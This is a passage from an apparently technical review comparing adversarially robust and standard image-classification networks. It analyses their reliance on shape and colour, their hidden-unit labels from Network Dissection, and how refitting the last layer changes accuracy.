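Chen and colleagues used only the 27,343 images that both ResNet-50s classified correctly, which removes the standard network's advantage in overall accuracy. These images make up 94% of those the robust network gets right but only 72% of those the standard one gets right, so the test leaves out more than 10,000 photographs that only the standard network classifies correctly.

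A rough calculation shows that selection cannot explain the whole conflict, which is mostly about how well standard networks do. On the selected images, the robust ResNet-50 classified about 14,700 black-and-white versions correctly, or 29.5% of the full validation set. Counting every other photograph it recognises as correct too would raise this to at most 32.7%. Kihara and colleagues' robust network scored 29.78%, so the two robust networks roughly agree. The same calculation puts the standard ResNet-50 between 9.3% and 30.7%, far below the 41.39% of Kihara and colleagues' standard network. Both ranges leave out images that a network recognises only after the conversion, which should be few.

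One possible reason is how the images were converted to black and white. With default settings, potrace divides light from dark at the same mid-grey in every image, removes small specks and smooths the outlines. Kihara and colleagues used Otsu's method, which does no smoothing and chooses the threshold that best separates the light and dark pixels of each image. Their images probably keep more fine texture, which a standard network can use, and are less likely to turn almost entirely black or white. Conversion cannot be the only reason, though, because Chen and colleagues' standard GoogLeNet scored 43.48% on images made with potrace.

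Kihara and colleagues also trained the two networks differently. They trained the standard network for 120 passes through the data with RandAugment, a procedure that randomly changes the contrast, colours and geometry of the training images. They trained the robust network for only 50 passes and left RandAugment out so that it would not interfere with the attacks. The robust network was therefore trained on fewer unusual images, which could have affected its accuracy a great deal, apart from any effect of adversarial training. When they retrained the standard network for 300 passes with stronger augmentation, its accuracy on sketches rose from 23.70% to 26.98%, a larger change than the 2.4-point difference between the standard and robust networks.

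The budgets are harder to compare. Kihara and colleagues report an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which is larger than the one that Gavrikov and colleagues pair with an ℓ2 budget of 3. However, Kihara and colleagues' actual training budget would have been much smaller if they applied the limit after *normalisation*, which subtracts the dataset's average pixel value and divides by the standard deviation (about 0.225 for ImageNet). A limit of 8/255 on normalised values allows changes of only about 1.8/255 in the original pixel values. Kihara and colleagues specify that their test attacks work on the original values, but do not specify this for their training attacks.

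Two results suggest that the robust ResNet-34 was trained with a small budget. Its clean accuracy is 66.02%, higher than the 63.86% of Gavrikov and colleagues' ResNet-50, which is deeper and was trained with a budget of only 4/255. Kihara and colleagues also report that all their models collapse under attacks larger than 1/255, which should not happen to a network that can withstand changes of 8/255. A small budget could explain why the network gained little on shape, since accuracy on saturated images generally rose with the budget in Zhang and Zhu's tests. It does not explain why the network lost accuracy, and the difference in augmentation is a better candidate for that.

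GoogLeNet's one-point gain on black-and-white images and the transformer's losses show that architecture matters too. The studies largely agree on sketches, however. Gavrikov and colleagues and Kihara and colleagues used sketches from the same collection, and every robust network in the two tables scores lower on them than its standard counterpart.

The silhouette results conflict less than they appear to, because the three studies scored answers differently. A robust ResNet-50 scored 60.62% in a study that restricted the answers to 16 categories, and 22.30% in one that counted any class within the right category as correct. A robust ResNet-34 scored only 3.28% in the third study, by Kihara and colleagues, which required the exact class. That is often impossible to identify from a silhouette, since ImageNet includes many dog breeds with nearly the same outline. Kihara and colleagues also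 extracted the silhouettes with a program that finds the most prominent object, which is not always the labelled one. Their test was so hard that it could hardly have revealed a difference between robust and standard networks. Robust networks did better on both of the easier tests, so a moderate advantage on silhouettes is the best-supported finding about shape alone.

### Training networks on shape

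All of these experiments train a network on photographs and then test it on other kinds of images, so a low score may only reflect how unfamiliar those images are. Training the network on shape-only images avoids this problem.

Kihara and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 from scratch on Canny edge maps of the ImageNet photographs. It classified 55.82% of the validation edge maps correctly, about three quarters of the accuracy that the standard ResNet-34 reaches on photographs. The standard network scored 10.83% on edge maps. The two sets of edge maps differ somewhat, because the test images received an extra blur and different thresholds, but that is unlikely to explain the 45-point gap. The standard network must fail mostly because it wasn't trained on edge maps, not because they contain too little information.

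Edge maps can contain texture as well as shape, so the 55.82% accuracy does not come from outlines alone. Fur, leaves and brickwork produce dense edges whose arrangement can reveal their texture. A network trained on silhouettes would give a better estimate of the accuracy possible from outlines alone, and that accuracy would probably be much lower.

Kihara and colleagues tested what each network had already learned by freezing all the layers except the last and training a new final layer on sketches. The standard network's accuracy on sketches rose from 23.70% to 62.2%, and the robust network's from 21.27% to 57.0%. The hidden layers of both networks therefore contain much more information about a sketch's class than the original final layers use. The new scores are 84% of the standard network's clean accuracy and 86% of the robust network's, so adversarial training again makes almost no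 difference to the share of clean accuracy a network can keep on sketches.

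## How accurate robust networks are on colour alone, and how much they depend on it

The average colour of an image accounts for at most about 14% of robust networks' above-chance accuracy on CIFAR-10 and less than 1% on ImageNet. Yet robust networks lose a larger fraction of their accuracy than standard networks do when photographs turn grey or change hue. Both results can hold because colour can separate classes that share a shape, even if it identifies hardly any class by itself.

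### Images reduced to one colour

Carletti and colleagues tested colour alone by replacing every pixel with the image's average colour, which leaves a uniform square with no shape, texture or arrangement of colours.

They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (32 by 32 pixel photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet. For the two CIFAR datasets they trained their own ResNet-18s, with ℓ2 budgets of up to 4, and they give mean-colour results for budgets of up to 2. For ImageNet they used existing networks of five architectures: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, two wider versions of ResNet-50, and VGG16, an older CNN. The ImageNet ResNets had ℓ2 budgets of 0.5, 3 and 5, and three of the four ResNet architectures also had versions with ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

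The table adds the above-chance share, calculated from each network's clean accuracy. The standard ResNet-50's clean accuracy comes from Gavrikov and colleagues, who used the same collection of networks.

| Dataset and network | ℓ2 budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on mean colour | Chance | Above-chance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Standard | not given | 8.00% | 10% | below zero |
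| | 0.5 | 88.34% | 16.66% | 10% | 8.5% |
| | 1 | 80.14% | 15.57% | 10% | 7.9% |
| | 2 | 64.43% | 17.57% | 10% | 13.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Standard | not given | 1.08% | 1% | near zero |
| | 0.5 | 63.68% | 1.18% | 1% | 0.3% |
| | 1 | 57.97% | 1.40% | 1% | 0.7% |
| | 2 | 49.73% | 2.76% | 1% | 3.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Standard | 75.80% | 0.264% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| | 0.5 | 73.16% | 0.340% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
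| | 3 | 62.83% | 0.370% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| | 5 | 56.13% | 0.428% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The largest share, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2, is

$$\frac{17.57 - 10}{64.43 - 10} = 13.9\%$$

This share is larger than at a budget of 0.5 mainly because clean accuracy fell by 24 points, while accuracy on mean colour rose by less than one point. On CIFAR-100, by contrast, the accuracy above chance grew almost tenfold, from 0.18 to 1.76 points.

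The standard network's 8.00% on CIFAR-10, or 800 of the 10,000 test images, is worse than guessing. Each class has 1,000 images, so giving the same answer every time would get exactly 1,000 right, and random guessing would rarely miss that number by more than about 60. The network must therefore have systematically matched colours to the wrong classes. Some of the gap between the standard and robust networks may reflect how each happens to respond to a blank image rather than how much each uses colour in photographs.

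On ImageNet, the robust ResNet-50 with a budget of 3 classified 185 of the 50,000 uniform images correctly, compared with 132 for the standard network and about 50 for random guessing. The validation set has 50 images per class, so as few as four classes with distinctive colours could account for all 185. In all five architectures, every robust network scored higher than its standard counterpart, but none reached 0.5% accuracy.

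The effect of the budget depends on the norm. With ℓ2 training, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 did better on mean colour as the budget grew. With ℓ∞ training, ResNet-18's score rose from 0.36% to 0.44%, but ResNet-50's stayed between 0.31% and 0.36%, with no upward trend.

Mean colour supports only a tiny share of accuracy on ImageNet, much smaller than on CIFAR, because three averages cannot separate 1,000 classes well. Attacks do not explain the difference, since mean colour withstands them better on ImageNet. By the earlier contrast-and-area calculation, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 3 can hide a difference in the mean of one colour channel on a 224 by 224 image only if it is below 0.027. On a CIFAR image, which has far fewer pixels, a budget of 2 is enough to hide differences of up to 0.125.

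### What uniform images leave out

This test can underestimate what robust networks get from colour because uniform images, like silhouettes, don't resemble anything in the training data. In a uniform image, the units that detect edges or patterns have nothing to respond to, so the later layers receive combinations of responses that never occurred during training.

Averaging also discards most of the colour information. An image that is half pure blue and half pure yellow averages to mid-grey, as does a picture of a grey wall. A network that recognised beaches by blue above yellow would lose that cue, even though the cue consists only of colours and their positions.

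The scores set a lower limit on the best accuracy possible from mean colour alone. On uniform images, a robust network can use only the mean colour to predict the class, and one such network classifies 17.57% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. A classifier trained on mean colours, or on colour histograms, which count how often each colour occurs, would show how much higher the accuracy from colour can be.

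Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and made three versions of each: a depth map for shape, four grey patches for texture, and a phase-scrambled image for colour. Phase scrambling keeps the strength of the waves that make up each colour channel but shifts them by random amounts, which breaks the object up into coloured clouds. They trained a separate ResNet-18 on each version, and another classifier that combined what the three had learned.

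They chose three small sets of classes by hand, according to whether shape, texture or colour seemed to define them. Each class had about 800 training images and 200 test images. They also asked 109 people to classify the same kinds of image. The above-chance share in the table compares the colour network with the combined classifier, which was about as accurate as a network trained on the intact objects.

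| Classes chosen for | Number of classes | Colour network | Combined classifier | Above-chance share of colour | People, colour images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 12 | 71% | 95% | 72% | 16.8% |
| Texture | 14 | 65% | 90% | 70% | 11.1% |
| Colour | 17 | 82% | 92% | 88% | 46.5% |

Shares of 70% or more are far higher than any in the mean-colour test, but they overstate what colour contributes. Phase scrambling preserves the balance of coarse and fine detail and the main directions of the lines, so the images still contain information about texture. Because the objects stood on an empty background, the scrambled images may also contain some information about their size and proportions. People did little better than chance on the first two sets, but the comparison is unfair to them because they saw two example images per class, while the network trained on hundreds.

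Ge and colleagues also tried to represent colour alone, by matching every pixel to the nearest of 27 reference colours and drawing stripes whose widths showed how much of the image each colour covered. These images contain none of the object's shape or texture, and Ge and colleagues report that they gave worse results than phase scrambling. The figures in the table are therefore too high for colour alone, and they would also be lower with 1,000 classes instead of 12 to 17. Still, they show that a network trained for the purpose can extract much more from colour and related statistics than the mean-colour test suggests. None of these networks was robust, so the figures don't show how much of this information a robust network uses.

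The same experiment measured both how accurate a network is on colour alone and how much a combined classifier depends on colour. On the classes chosen for shape, the colour network reached 71% accuracy. When Ge and colleagues left colour out of the classifier that combined it with shape and texture, accuracy fell only from 95% to 89%, because shape and texture already identified most of the objects.

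### Coloured frames

Carletti and colleagues tested the effect of colour in ordinary photographs by adding a red, green, blue or white frame. The frames were 1 to 4 pixels thick on CIFAR-10 and 1 to 20 pixels thick on ImageNet. A 5-pixel frame takes up less than 9% of an ImageNet image and would not stop a person from recognising the object. Averaged over the four colours, this frame reduced the accuracy of robust networks by more than twice as much as that of standard ones. The loss also varied more between colours in the robust networks.

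Carletti and colleagues conclude that robust networks rely on a "delicate balance" of summary statistics such as colour. The frame shifts the image's average colour, but it also adds four long, straight, high-contrast edges. A robust network should respond strongly to this kind of pattern if the contrast-and-area account is right.

A short calculation shows how little of the alteration is a shift in average colour. Suppose the frame covers a fraction f of an image with N values and changes each value under it by an amount a. The squared ℓ2 size of the whole change is Nfa². The average of the image moves by fa, and a uniform shift of that size has a squared ℓ2 size of N(fa)². The uniform shift therefore accounts for

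$$\frac{N(fa)^2}{Nfa^2} = f$$

of the total, or about 9% for a 5-pixel frame. The other 91% is the contrast between the frame and the rest of the picture.

The change is also far larger than those covered in adversarial training, so robustness to small changes gives no reason to expect robustness to this one. If the border of the photograph is mid-grey, each of the four frame colours changes every value under it by 0.5. Over 4,380 pixels with three values each, the change has an ℓ2 size of about 57, or 19 times a budget of 3.

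Another experiment by Carletti and colleagues suggests that colour is not the only cause. They placed four copies of a photograph side by side in a larger image, which leaves the proportion of every colour unchanged. Robust networks again lost more accuracy than standard ones. Carletti and colleagues suggest that robust networks may depend more on the object being near the centre.

The variation between frame colours is better evidence that colour matters, since all four frames have the same geometry. Brightness could still explain part of the result, because a white frame is much lighter than a blue one and stands out more against a dark photograph. Two further tests would separate the effect of average colour from that of added edges. A frame in each photograph's own average colour would add edges without changing that average. A faint tint over the whole photograph could shift the average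 as much as the coloured frame does without adding edges.

### Grey photographs and rotated hues

Greyscale conversion and hue rotation test reliance on colour more directly, because they leave the objects in place and add no frame. Kihara and colleagues made both changes to the ImageNet validation photographs and tested the same standard and adversarially trained ResNet-34s as in their shape tests. Hue is a colour's position on the colour wheel, so rotating it by 120 degrees turns red into green and green into blue. The researchers averaged accuracy over ten rotations, from 0 to 324 degrees in steps of 36.

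This average includes the 0-degree angle, which leaves the photograph unchanged, so the table also gives the average over the nine nonzero angles, calculated from the published figures.

| Test images | Standard | Robust | Above-chance share kept, standard | Above-chance share kept, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 73.90% | 66.02% | 100% | 100% |
| Hue rotation, ten angles | 61.8% | 50.6% | 84% | 77% |
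| Hue rotation, without 0 degrees | 60.5% | 48.9% | 82% | 74% |
| Greyscale | 62.45% | 49.50% | 84% | 75% |

The robust network scored 11.2 points below the standard one over the ten angles. Most of that gap already existed on unaltered photographs, so the share of its accuracy that each network lost is more informative. Without correct colours, the robust network lost about a quarter, and the standard network lost between a sixth and a fifth.

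Rotating the hues in the photographs hurt both networks only slightly more than removing colour altogether. The robust network lost 17.1 points on average with rotated hues and 16.5 with greyscale images. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from losing the right colours, and little from false colours leading the network to another class. The comparison is approximate because both changes also affect brightness patterns. Greyscale conversion hides outlines between colours of equal brightness. Hue rotation keeps the largest of a pixel's three colour values fixed, but it can still make the pixel lighter or darker. For example, it can turn pure yellow, which has two channels at full strength, into pure blue, which has only one.

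Grey photographs contain enough information for high accuracy. Kihara and colleagues trained another ResNet-34 to classify colour photographs and to match the predictions of a network trained on grey ones. It scored 74.60% in colour and 69.51% in grey, so it kept 93% of its accuracy. The robust network lost a quarter of its accuracy on grey photographs, which must be largely because it learned to rely on colour.

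Kihara and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses fine texture and so makes the network depend more on other cues, including colour. This agrees with the contrast-and-area account. However, adversarial training may not explain all of the measured difference, because the standard network was trained for longer and with RandAugment, which varies colours.

Kihara and colleagues' retraining of the standard network gives a rough idea of how much such differences matter. With longer training and stronger augmentation, the share it kept under the nine hue rotations rose from 82% to 84%, a small change compared with the gap of about eight points between the standard and robust networks. But leaving out RandAugment entirely could matter more than strengthening the procedure did, so this comparison cannot rule out augmentation as a major cause of the gap. Settling this would require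 an adversarially trained network with the same augmentation.

Neither a preference for shape nor robustness to noise seems to determine how much a network depends on colour. The network that Kihara and colleagues trained partly on stylised images had twice the standard network's shape bias, but it kept about 87% of its accuracy on grey photographs, close to the standard network's 84%. A network trained with random noise kept 85%. Both of these networks were trained with RandAugment, but the adversarially trained network was not, so its greater loss of accuracy could come from the adversarial training or from the lack of RandAugment.

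### Smaller losses with sixteen categories

Gavrikov and colleagues report much higher scores for images with altered colours, using the same 16 broad categories as in their other tests. The robust CNNs in the table were trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 or an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

| Network | Colour test: standard | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | False-colour test: standard | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.47% | 86.25% | 84.69% | 93.39% | 85.27% | 83.57% |
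| ResNet-50 | 97.19% | 92.81% | 91.25% | 95.62% | 90.71% | 91.07% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 98.28% | 94.69% | 95.00% | 97.23% | 93.39% | 94.73% |
| XCiT-S12 (transformer) | 98.91% | not tested | 96.88% | 98.75% | not tested | 96.88% |

Gavrikov and colleagues average each test over its conditions, so these accuracies are not for grey or falsely coloured images alone. The colour test includes ordinary colour images as well as grey ones, and the false-colour test probably includes images in their true colours. These unaltered images are easy, so they raise the averages and hide part of any loss.

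The averages still limit how large the loss can be. Suppose half the images in the colour test are grey. If the ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 3 classified every colour image correctly, its accuracy on grey images would be

$$2 \times 92.81\% - 100\% = 85.6\%$$

so it would lose 14.4 points by losing colour. That is the largest possible loss, and if the network did equally well on both halves, the loss would be zero. For the standard ResNet-50, the largest possible loss is 5.6 points. The averages therefore cannot show whether the robust network depends more on colour or is only less accurate on both kinds of image.

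Even the largest possible losses are smaller than those that Kihara and colleagues found with all 1,000 classes, where the robust network lost 25% of its accuracy on grey photographs and the standard network lost about 16%. A likely reason is that the 16 categories are coarser and do not require the distinctions that colour helps with most. Without colour, a network may confuse two bird species with the same build, but both answers count as correct if the category is "bird".

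### Useless alone, useful together with shape

Colour sometimes helps only in combination with other features, as with school buses. Nearly all school buses in the United States are yellow, but lemons, taxis and many flowers are yellow too, so a plain yellow square is weak evidence for "school bus". Once the outline and windows show that the object is a bus, the yellow is enough to identify it as a school bus.

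Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much colour matters to a standard VGG16. Their main method searches for the smallest set of pixel values that preserves the network's answer. For school buses it kept mostly yellow, while for minivans it kept mostly edges, often without their original colour. To check this, they took test images that the network had classified correctly and swapped the colour channels in two ways, one turning pure yellow into magenta and the other into cyan. Across the two swaps, the network still recognised an average of 83.3% of 21 minivans but only 8.3% of 42 school buses.

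Dependence on colour varied across ImageNet classes. In 80 of the 1,000 classes, at least three quarters of the images were no longer classified correctly after the swap. An average loss can therefore combine classes where colour hardly matters with others where classification fails almost completely without it. Wagner and colleagues did not test a robust network, so it is unknown whether adversarial training increases the dependence within these classes or spreads it to others.

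An invented dataset shows how colour can be almost worthless by itself and still support a quarter of a network's accuracy. It has 1,000 equally common classes:

- 500 classes each have a shape of their own. Half of these classes are yellow and half are blue.
- The other 500 classes form 250 pairs. The two classes in a pair have the same shape, but one is yellow and the other is blue.

A network that uses both cues perfectly classifies every image correctly. With colour alone, it can narrow the answer down to 500 classes and must then guess, so it scores 0.2%. With shape alone, it always recognises the 500 classes that have their own shape and gets half of the paired classes right by guessing:

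$$0.5 \times 100\% + 0.5 \times 50\% = 75\%$$

Removing colour therefore lowers accuracy by 25 points, although colour alone gives only (0.2 − 0.1) / (100 − 0.1), or 0.1%, of the above-chance accuracy. These figures resemble those for robust networks on ImageNet, where the ResNet-50 kept 0.4% of its above-chance accuracy on mean colour and the ResNet-34 lost 25% on grey photographs.

The example also shows why a small above-chance share should not count as evidence that a cue is unimportant. Colour halves the number of possible classes here, which provides about a tenth of the information needed to identify the class, since halving 1,000 about ten times leaves one. This barely raises top-choice accuracy, because a guess among 500 classes is nearly always wrong. When only two classes of the same shape remain, the same halving raises accuracy by 50 points.

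## What the hidden units and the learned representation show

The changes that adversarial training makes to hidden units partly fit the claim that robust networks have simpler features, but they do not show which cue decides a classification. The hidden layers of a robust network also contain useful information that its final layer does not use.

### Matching units to labelled image regions

A unit in a convolutional layer, also called a channel, applies one filter at every position of its input. The resulting grid of responses is its activation map, or feature map. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that compares these maps with image regions that people have labelled. Its image collection, Broden, has labels for 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. A pixel can have several labels, such as "cat",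 "leg" and "black".

1. Run all the images through the network and record each unit's activation maps.
2. For each unit, find the threshold that only 0.5% of its responses exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and mark the region above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked regions with the labelled regions of every concept.

If M_k(x) is the region that unit k marks in image x, and L_c(x) is the region labelled with concept c, the score is the intersection over union (IoU):

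$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector of a concept if the score exceeds 0.04, and label it with only its best-scoring concept. This cut-off is stricter than it looks. Suppose red covers 5% of all pixels. A unit that marks 0.5% of the pixels, all of them red, scores 0.5 / 5, or 0.10, while a unit that marks the same number at random scores about 0.005. If a colour covers more than an eighth of all pixels, a unit that marks 0.5% of them can hardly reach 0.04 for that colour.

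The labels are least reliable in early layers. In an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, human raters accepted the method's labels for 71% of the interpretable units in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first. They accepted labels written by other people for 91% in the last layer and 82% in the first.

### More colour and texture detectors, fewer object detectors

Chen and colleagues applied Network Dissection to their three pairs of standard and robust networks. The robust GoogLeNet had 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors than the standard one, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer part detectors. The robust AlexNet had 117% more colour detectors than its standard counterpart but only 7% more texture detectors, and it had 28% fewer object detectors.

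The large percentage increases in colour detectors start from a small base. The standard ResNet-50 had 127 colour detectors among the 3,904 channels tested, or about 3%. Across the three architectures, between 10% and 15% of the tested units moved from higher-level concepts to colours and textures, so most units kept the same general kind of label.

The units also detected different objects. The robust AlexNet had 30 fewer dog detectors, 13 fewer cat detectors and 11 fewer person detectors, but 40 more sky detectors and 12 more ceiling detectors. Sky and ceilings are large, fairly uniform areas, so this fits the contrast-and-area account.

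Chen and colleagues also counted how many concepts each unit matched with an IoU of at least 0.01. AlexNet's units matched 26.07 concepts on average after standard training and 22.43 after adversarial training, a fall of 14%. They interpret the fall as a sign that each unit responds to a narrower range of inputs. Overlapping labels could explain part of it, because a unit that detects dogs' heads can match "dog", "head", "ear" and "muzzle". If such a unit becomes a colour detector, it may match fewer labels even though it responds to a wider variety of scenes.

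The shift towards low-level detectors also occurred without adversarial training. A ResNet-50 trained only on stylised images, with a shape bias of 81.37%, had more colour and texture detectors and fewer object detectors than the standard network. Further training on ordinary photographs reversed both changes, and 79.7% of the network's decisions then matched texture.

### Smoother filters, with an exception

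Chen and colleagues measured the filters' smoothness using total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring weights. A lower value means a smoother filter.

| Architecture | Standard | Robust | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 110.20 | 63.59 | −42% |
| GoogLeNet | 36.53 | 22.79 | −38% |
| ResNet-50 | 18.35 | 19.96 | +9% |

The robust ResNet-50 is the exception. Its filters are slightly rougher on average than the standard network's, although its first layer is still smoother. It has the strongest shape bias of the three robust networks, so a preference for shape does not require smoother filters throughout. Halving every weight also halves the total variation without changing the filters' pattern, and Chen and colleagues do not mention correcting for this.

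Smooth filters in the first layer block some noise. When Chen and colleagues added random noise to photographs, the first-layer activation maps of the robust AlexNet stayed about as smooth as before, while those of the standard AlexNet became rougher.

*High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether smoothness is enough for robustness by smoothing the first-layer filters of a trained standard network. The strongest smoothing raised accuracy under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.03 from 0.3% to 8.6%, but lowered clean accuracy from 85.6% to 63.1%. An adversarially trained network reached 40.3% under the same attack, with 70.7% clean accuracy. Smoothing therefore gave about a fifth of the robustness gain from adversarial training and lowered clean accuracy more. The benefit of smoothing may be larger than this test shows, since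 the later layers were not retrained to fit the new filters.

A much larger survey describes a different change in the first layer. *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) compared 71 public networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness with normally trained networks of the same architectures. Among the networks for the two CIFAR datasets, almost all the robust ones had many first-layer filters that mostly weight the central pixel. Such a filter adds up the pixel's colour values without blurring them. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that the ReLU then removes small perturbations by thresholding. For example, if a filter outputs the pixel's brightness minus 0.5, a change in brightness from 0.30 to 0.33 leaves the ReLU's output at zero.

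The robust networks' filters were also more varied, less often close to zero and less similar to one another. In the deepest layers, the standard filters mostly resembled simple blurs, while the robust ones had richer structure. These differences are hard to reconcile with a general claim that adversarial training makes the parts of a network simpler. But they shrank on harder datasets and nearly vanished on ImageNet, where the networks were smaller and less robust. The survey therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the results for Chen and colleagues' ImageNet networks.

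### Why a network that prefers shape has more texture detectors

Robust networks classify cue-conflict images by shape rather than texture, yet they have more units labelled as texture detectors. This is partly because Broden has no category for lines, outlines or silhouettes, so a unit that detects contours gets the label of whichever concept matches it best, often a texture. Among the robust AlexNet's units labelled "striped", one in the first layer responds to edges, one in the second to vertical bars, and later ones to tools, grids and zebras. Later layers can assemble edges and bars into outlines.

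A unit's label describes which images activate it most, but the unit's effect on the classification depends on later layers. To measure that effect, Chen and colleagues set one channel at a time to zero and classified the cue-conflict images again. A channel's Shape score is the number of images originally assigned to the shape's class that the network reassigned when that channel was set to zero. Its Texture score is the same count for images originally assigned to the texture's class.

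Removing a unit labelled as a texture detector also changed shape decisions. One such unit in the robust AlexNet, labelled "banded", had a Shape score of 17 and a Texture score of 19, and helped the network recognise knives and bottles by both shape and texture. In the standard AlexNet, a unit labelled "cobwebbed" that responds to animal fur had a Shape score of 3 and a Texture score of 17. On average, the texture-labelled units of the standard AlexNet had Texture scores almost twice as high as their Shape scores, while those of the robust AlexNet had roughly equal scores. Chen and colleagues conclude that most units in robust networks detect low-level features and help recognise both shape and texture.

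The scores show that texture-labelled units contribute to shape decisions, but equal counts do not mean equal importance, because each network makes more of one kind of decision than the other. The standard AlexNet makes 2.8 texture decisions for every shape decision. If removing a unit changes twice as many texture decisions as shape decisions, the network loses shape decisions at about 1.4 times the rate of texture decisions. The robust AlexNet makes 1.9 shape decisions for every texture decision, so if it loses equal numbers of both, it loses texture decisions at 1.9 times the rate of shape decisions.

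Adjusting for the number of decisions reverses the comparison. Texture-labelled units then seem to matter more for shape in the standard network and more for texture in the robust one. This is probably because the cue each network uses less often wins only by narrow margins, which almost any disturbance can overturn. The averages may therefore reflect the size of each network's decision margins as much as what its units do.

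Network Dissection can also miss information that no single unit represents. Bau and colleagues showed this by rotating the representation in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of all 256 old ones. The rotation lost no information, since the next layer can undo it, but the number of different concepts that had a detector fell by 80%. Adversarial training could similarly reduce the number of object detectors by spreading information about objects over more units.

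*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) criticises Network Dissection for using a fixed vocabulary and examining only single units. Networks may represent more features than they have units by giving each feature its own combination of units, an arrangement called superposition. One unit then contributes to several unrelated features, and a single label describes only one of them.

### Redundant maps and the capacity hypothesis

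Carletti and colleagues compared feature maps with one another instead of examining what each detects. They grouped maps whose cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps are proportional, exceeded 0.95, and called every map in a group of two or more redundant. Robust networks had more redundant maps than standard ones, especially in higher-capacity architectures, and redundancy rose with robustness. Robust networks also had more maps that were *always densely active*, meaning that at least 95% of their values were above a threshold for every image in the dataset.

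The two findings may overlap. Suppose two maps have the same positive average c and vary around it independently, each with standard deviation σ. Their cosine similarity is about

$$\frac{c^2}{c^2+\sigma^2}$$

which exceeds 0.95 once c is more than about 4.4 times σ. Two maps with unrelated patterns would then count as redundant just because both are strongly positive everywhere. Subtracting each map's average before comparing them would separate real duplication from this effect.

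Carletti and colleagues propose that redundancy and constant activity reduce a robust network's effective capacity, so it has difficulty representing complex concepts and relies on simple features such as colour. This is a conjecture, because they observed these properties together but did not test whether changing one changes the others. The cause could also run the other way. If attacks make many fine patterns useless, a network needs fewer distinct maps and can use the rest as duplicates, which help average out perturbations. Carletti and colleagues also suggest that always-active maps might regulate the other maps, in which case they would not be wasted capacity.

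Several experiments could test the hypothesis:

- If a shortage of capacity causes the biases, robust networks should lose them as they get wider. The existing evidence does not support this, since neither shape accuracy nor accuracy on mean colour changes consistently with width.
- Standard training with very few channels should produce a similar reliance on shape and colour without any attacks.
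- Penalising similar feature maps during adversarial training should weaken the biases, provided that the network stays equally robust.
- Redundancy should appear before the biases during training. Carletti and colleagues themselves propose tracking redundancy over the course of training.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, come closest to testing the first step, the loss of capacity. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. If pattern i accounts for a share p_i of the total activity, the effective number of features is

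$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Four equally active patterns give F = 4, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give about 2.6.

Adversarial training reduced the number of effective features in some cases and increased it in others. The number fell by up to 60% with small networks or ten-class tasks, but rose by up to 100% with two classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the deep layers grew up to fourfold. The increase in the deep layers disappeared when the network was a quarter of its normal width.

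These results are evidence against a universal loss of capacity, and they fit poorly with Carletti and colleagues' finding that redundancy is greatest in larger networks. The two measures can still give different results for the same layer, since many similar maps may combine into many different patterns. Bereska and colleagues warn that their counts depend on how they train the autoencoder and are suitable only for comparisons. They did not measure shape or colour preferences, so it is unknown whether networks that lose features rely more on simple cues than networks that gain them.

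### Refitting the last layer

A CNN's last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the features from the layers below. Carletti and colleagues froze all but the last layer of robust networks, then reset that layer and retrained it on unaltered images for 15 passes through the data. They then measured robust accuracy with the same ℓ2 budget as the original adversarial training.

| Dataset and network | Budget | Clean, original | Clean, refitted | Robust, original | Robust, refitted |
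|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.5 | 88.34% | 88.78% | 68.30% | 67.16% |
| | 2 | 64.43% | 72.23% | 33.38% | 20.36% |
| | 4 | 46.54% | 56.48% | 16.26% | 4.87% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 4 | 27.42% | 39.56% | 6.35% | 1.67% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3 | 62.83% | 64.06% | 38.94% | 34.53% |
| | 5 | 56.13% | 58.70% | 27.78% | 22.10% |

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4, refitting the last layer raised clean accuracy by almost 10 points and removed 70% of the network's robust accuracy. The features had not changed, so they must already have contained predictive information that the original last layer did not use. Much of that information is easy to attack, which explains why adversarial training gave it little weight. Carletti and colleagues suggest that such features may be left over from early in training, when the attacks were still weak.

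A robust classifier may therefore use a simple decision rule, relying mainly on a few coarse cues, while its hidden layers also represent others. Tests with silhouettes or grey photographs measure how the whole classifier, including its last layer, responds to an image. Kihara and colleagues' refitting experiment with sketches showed the same gap between what the hidden layers represent and what the classifier uses, in both standard and robust networks.

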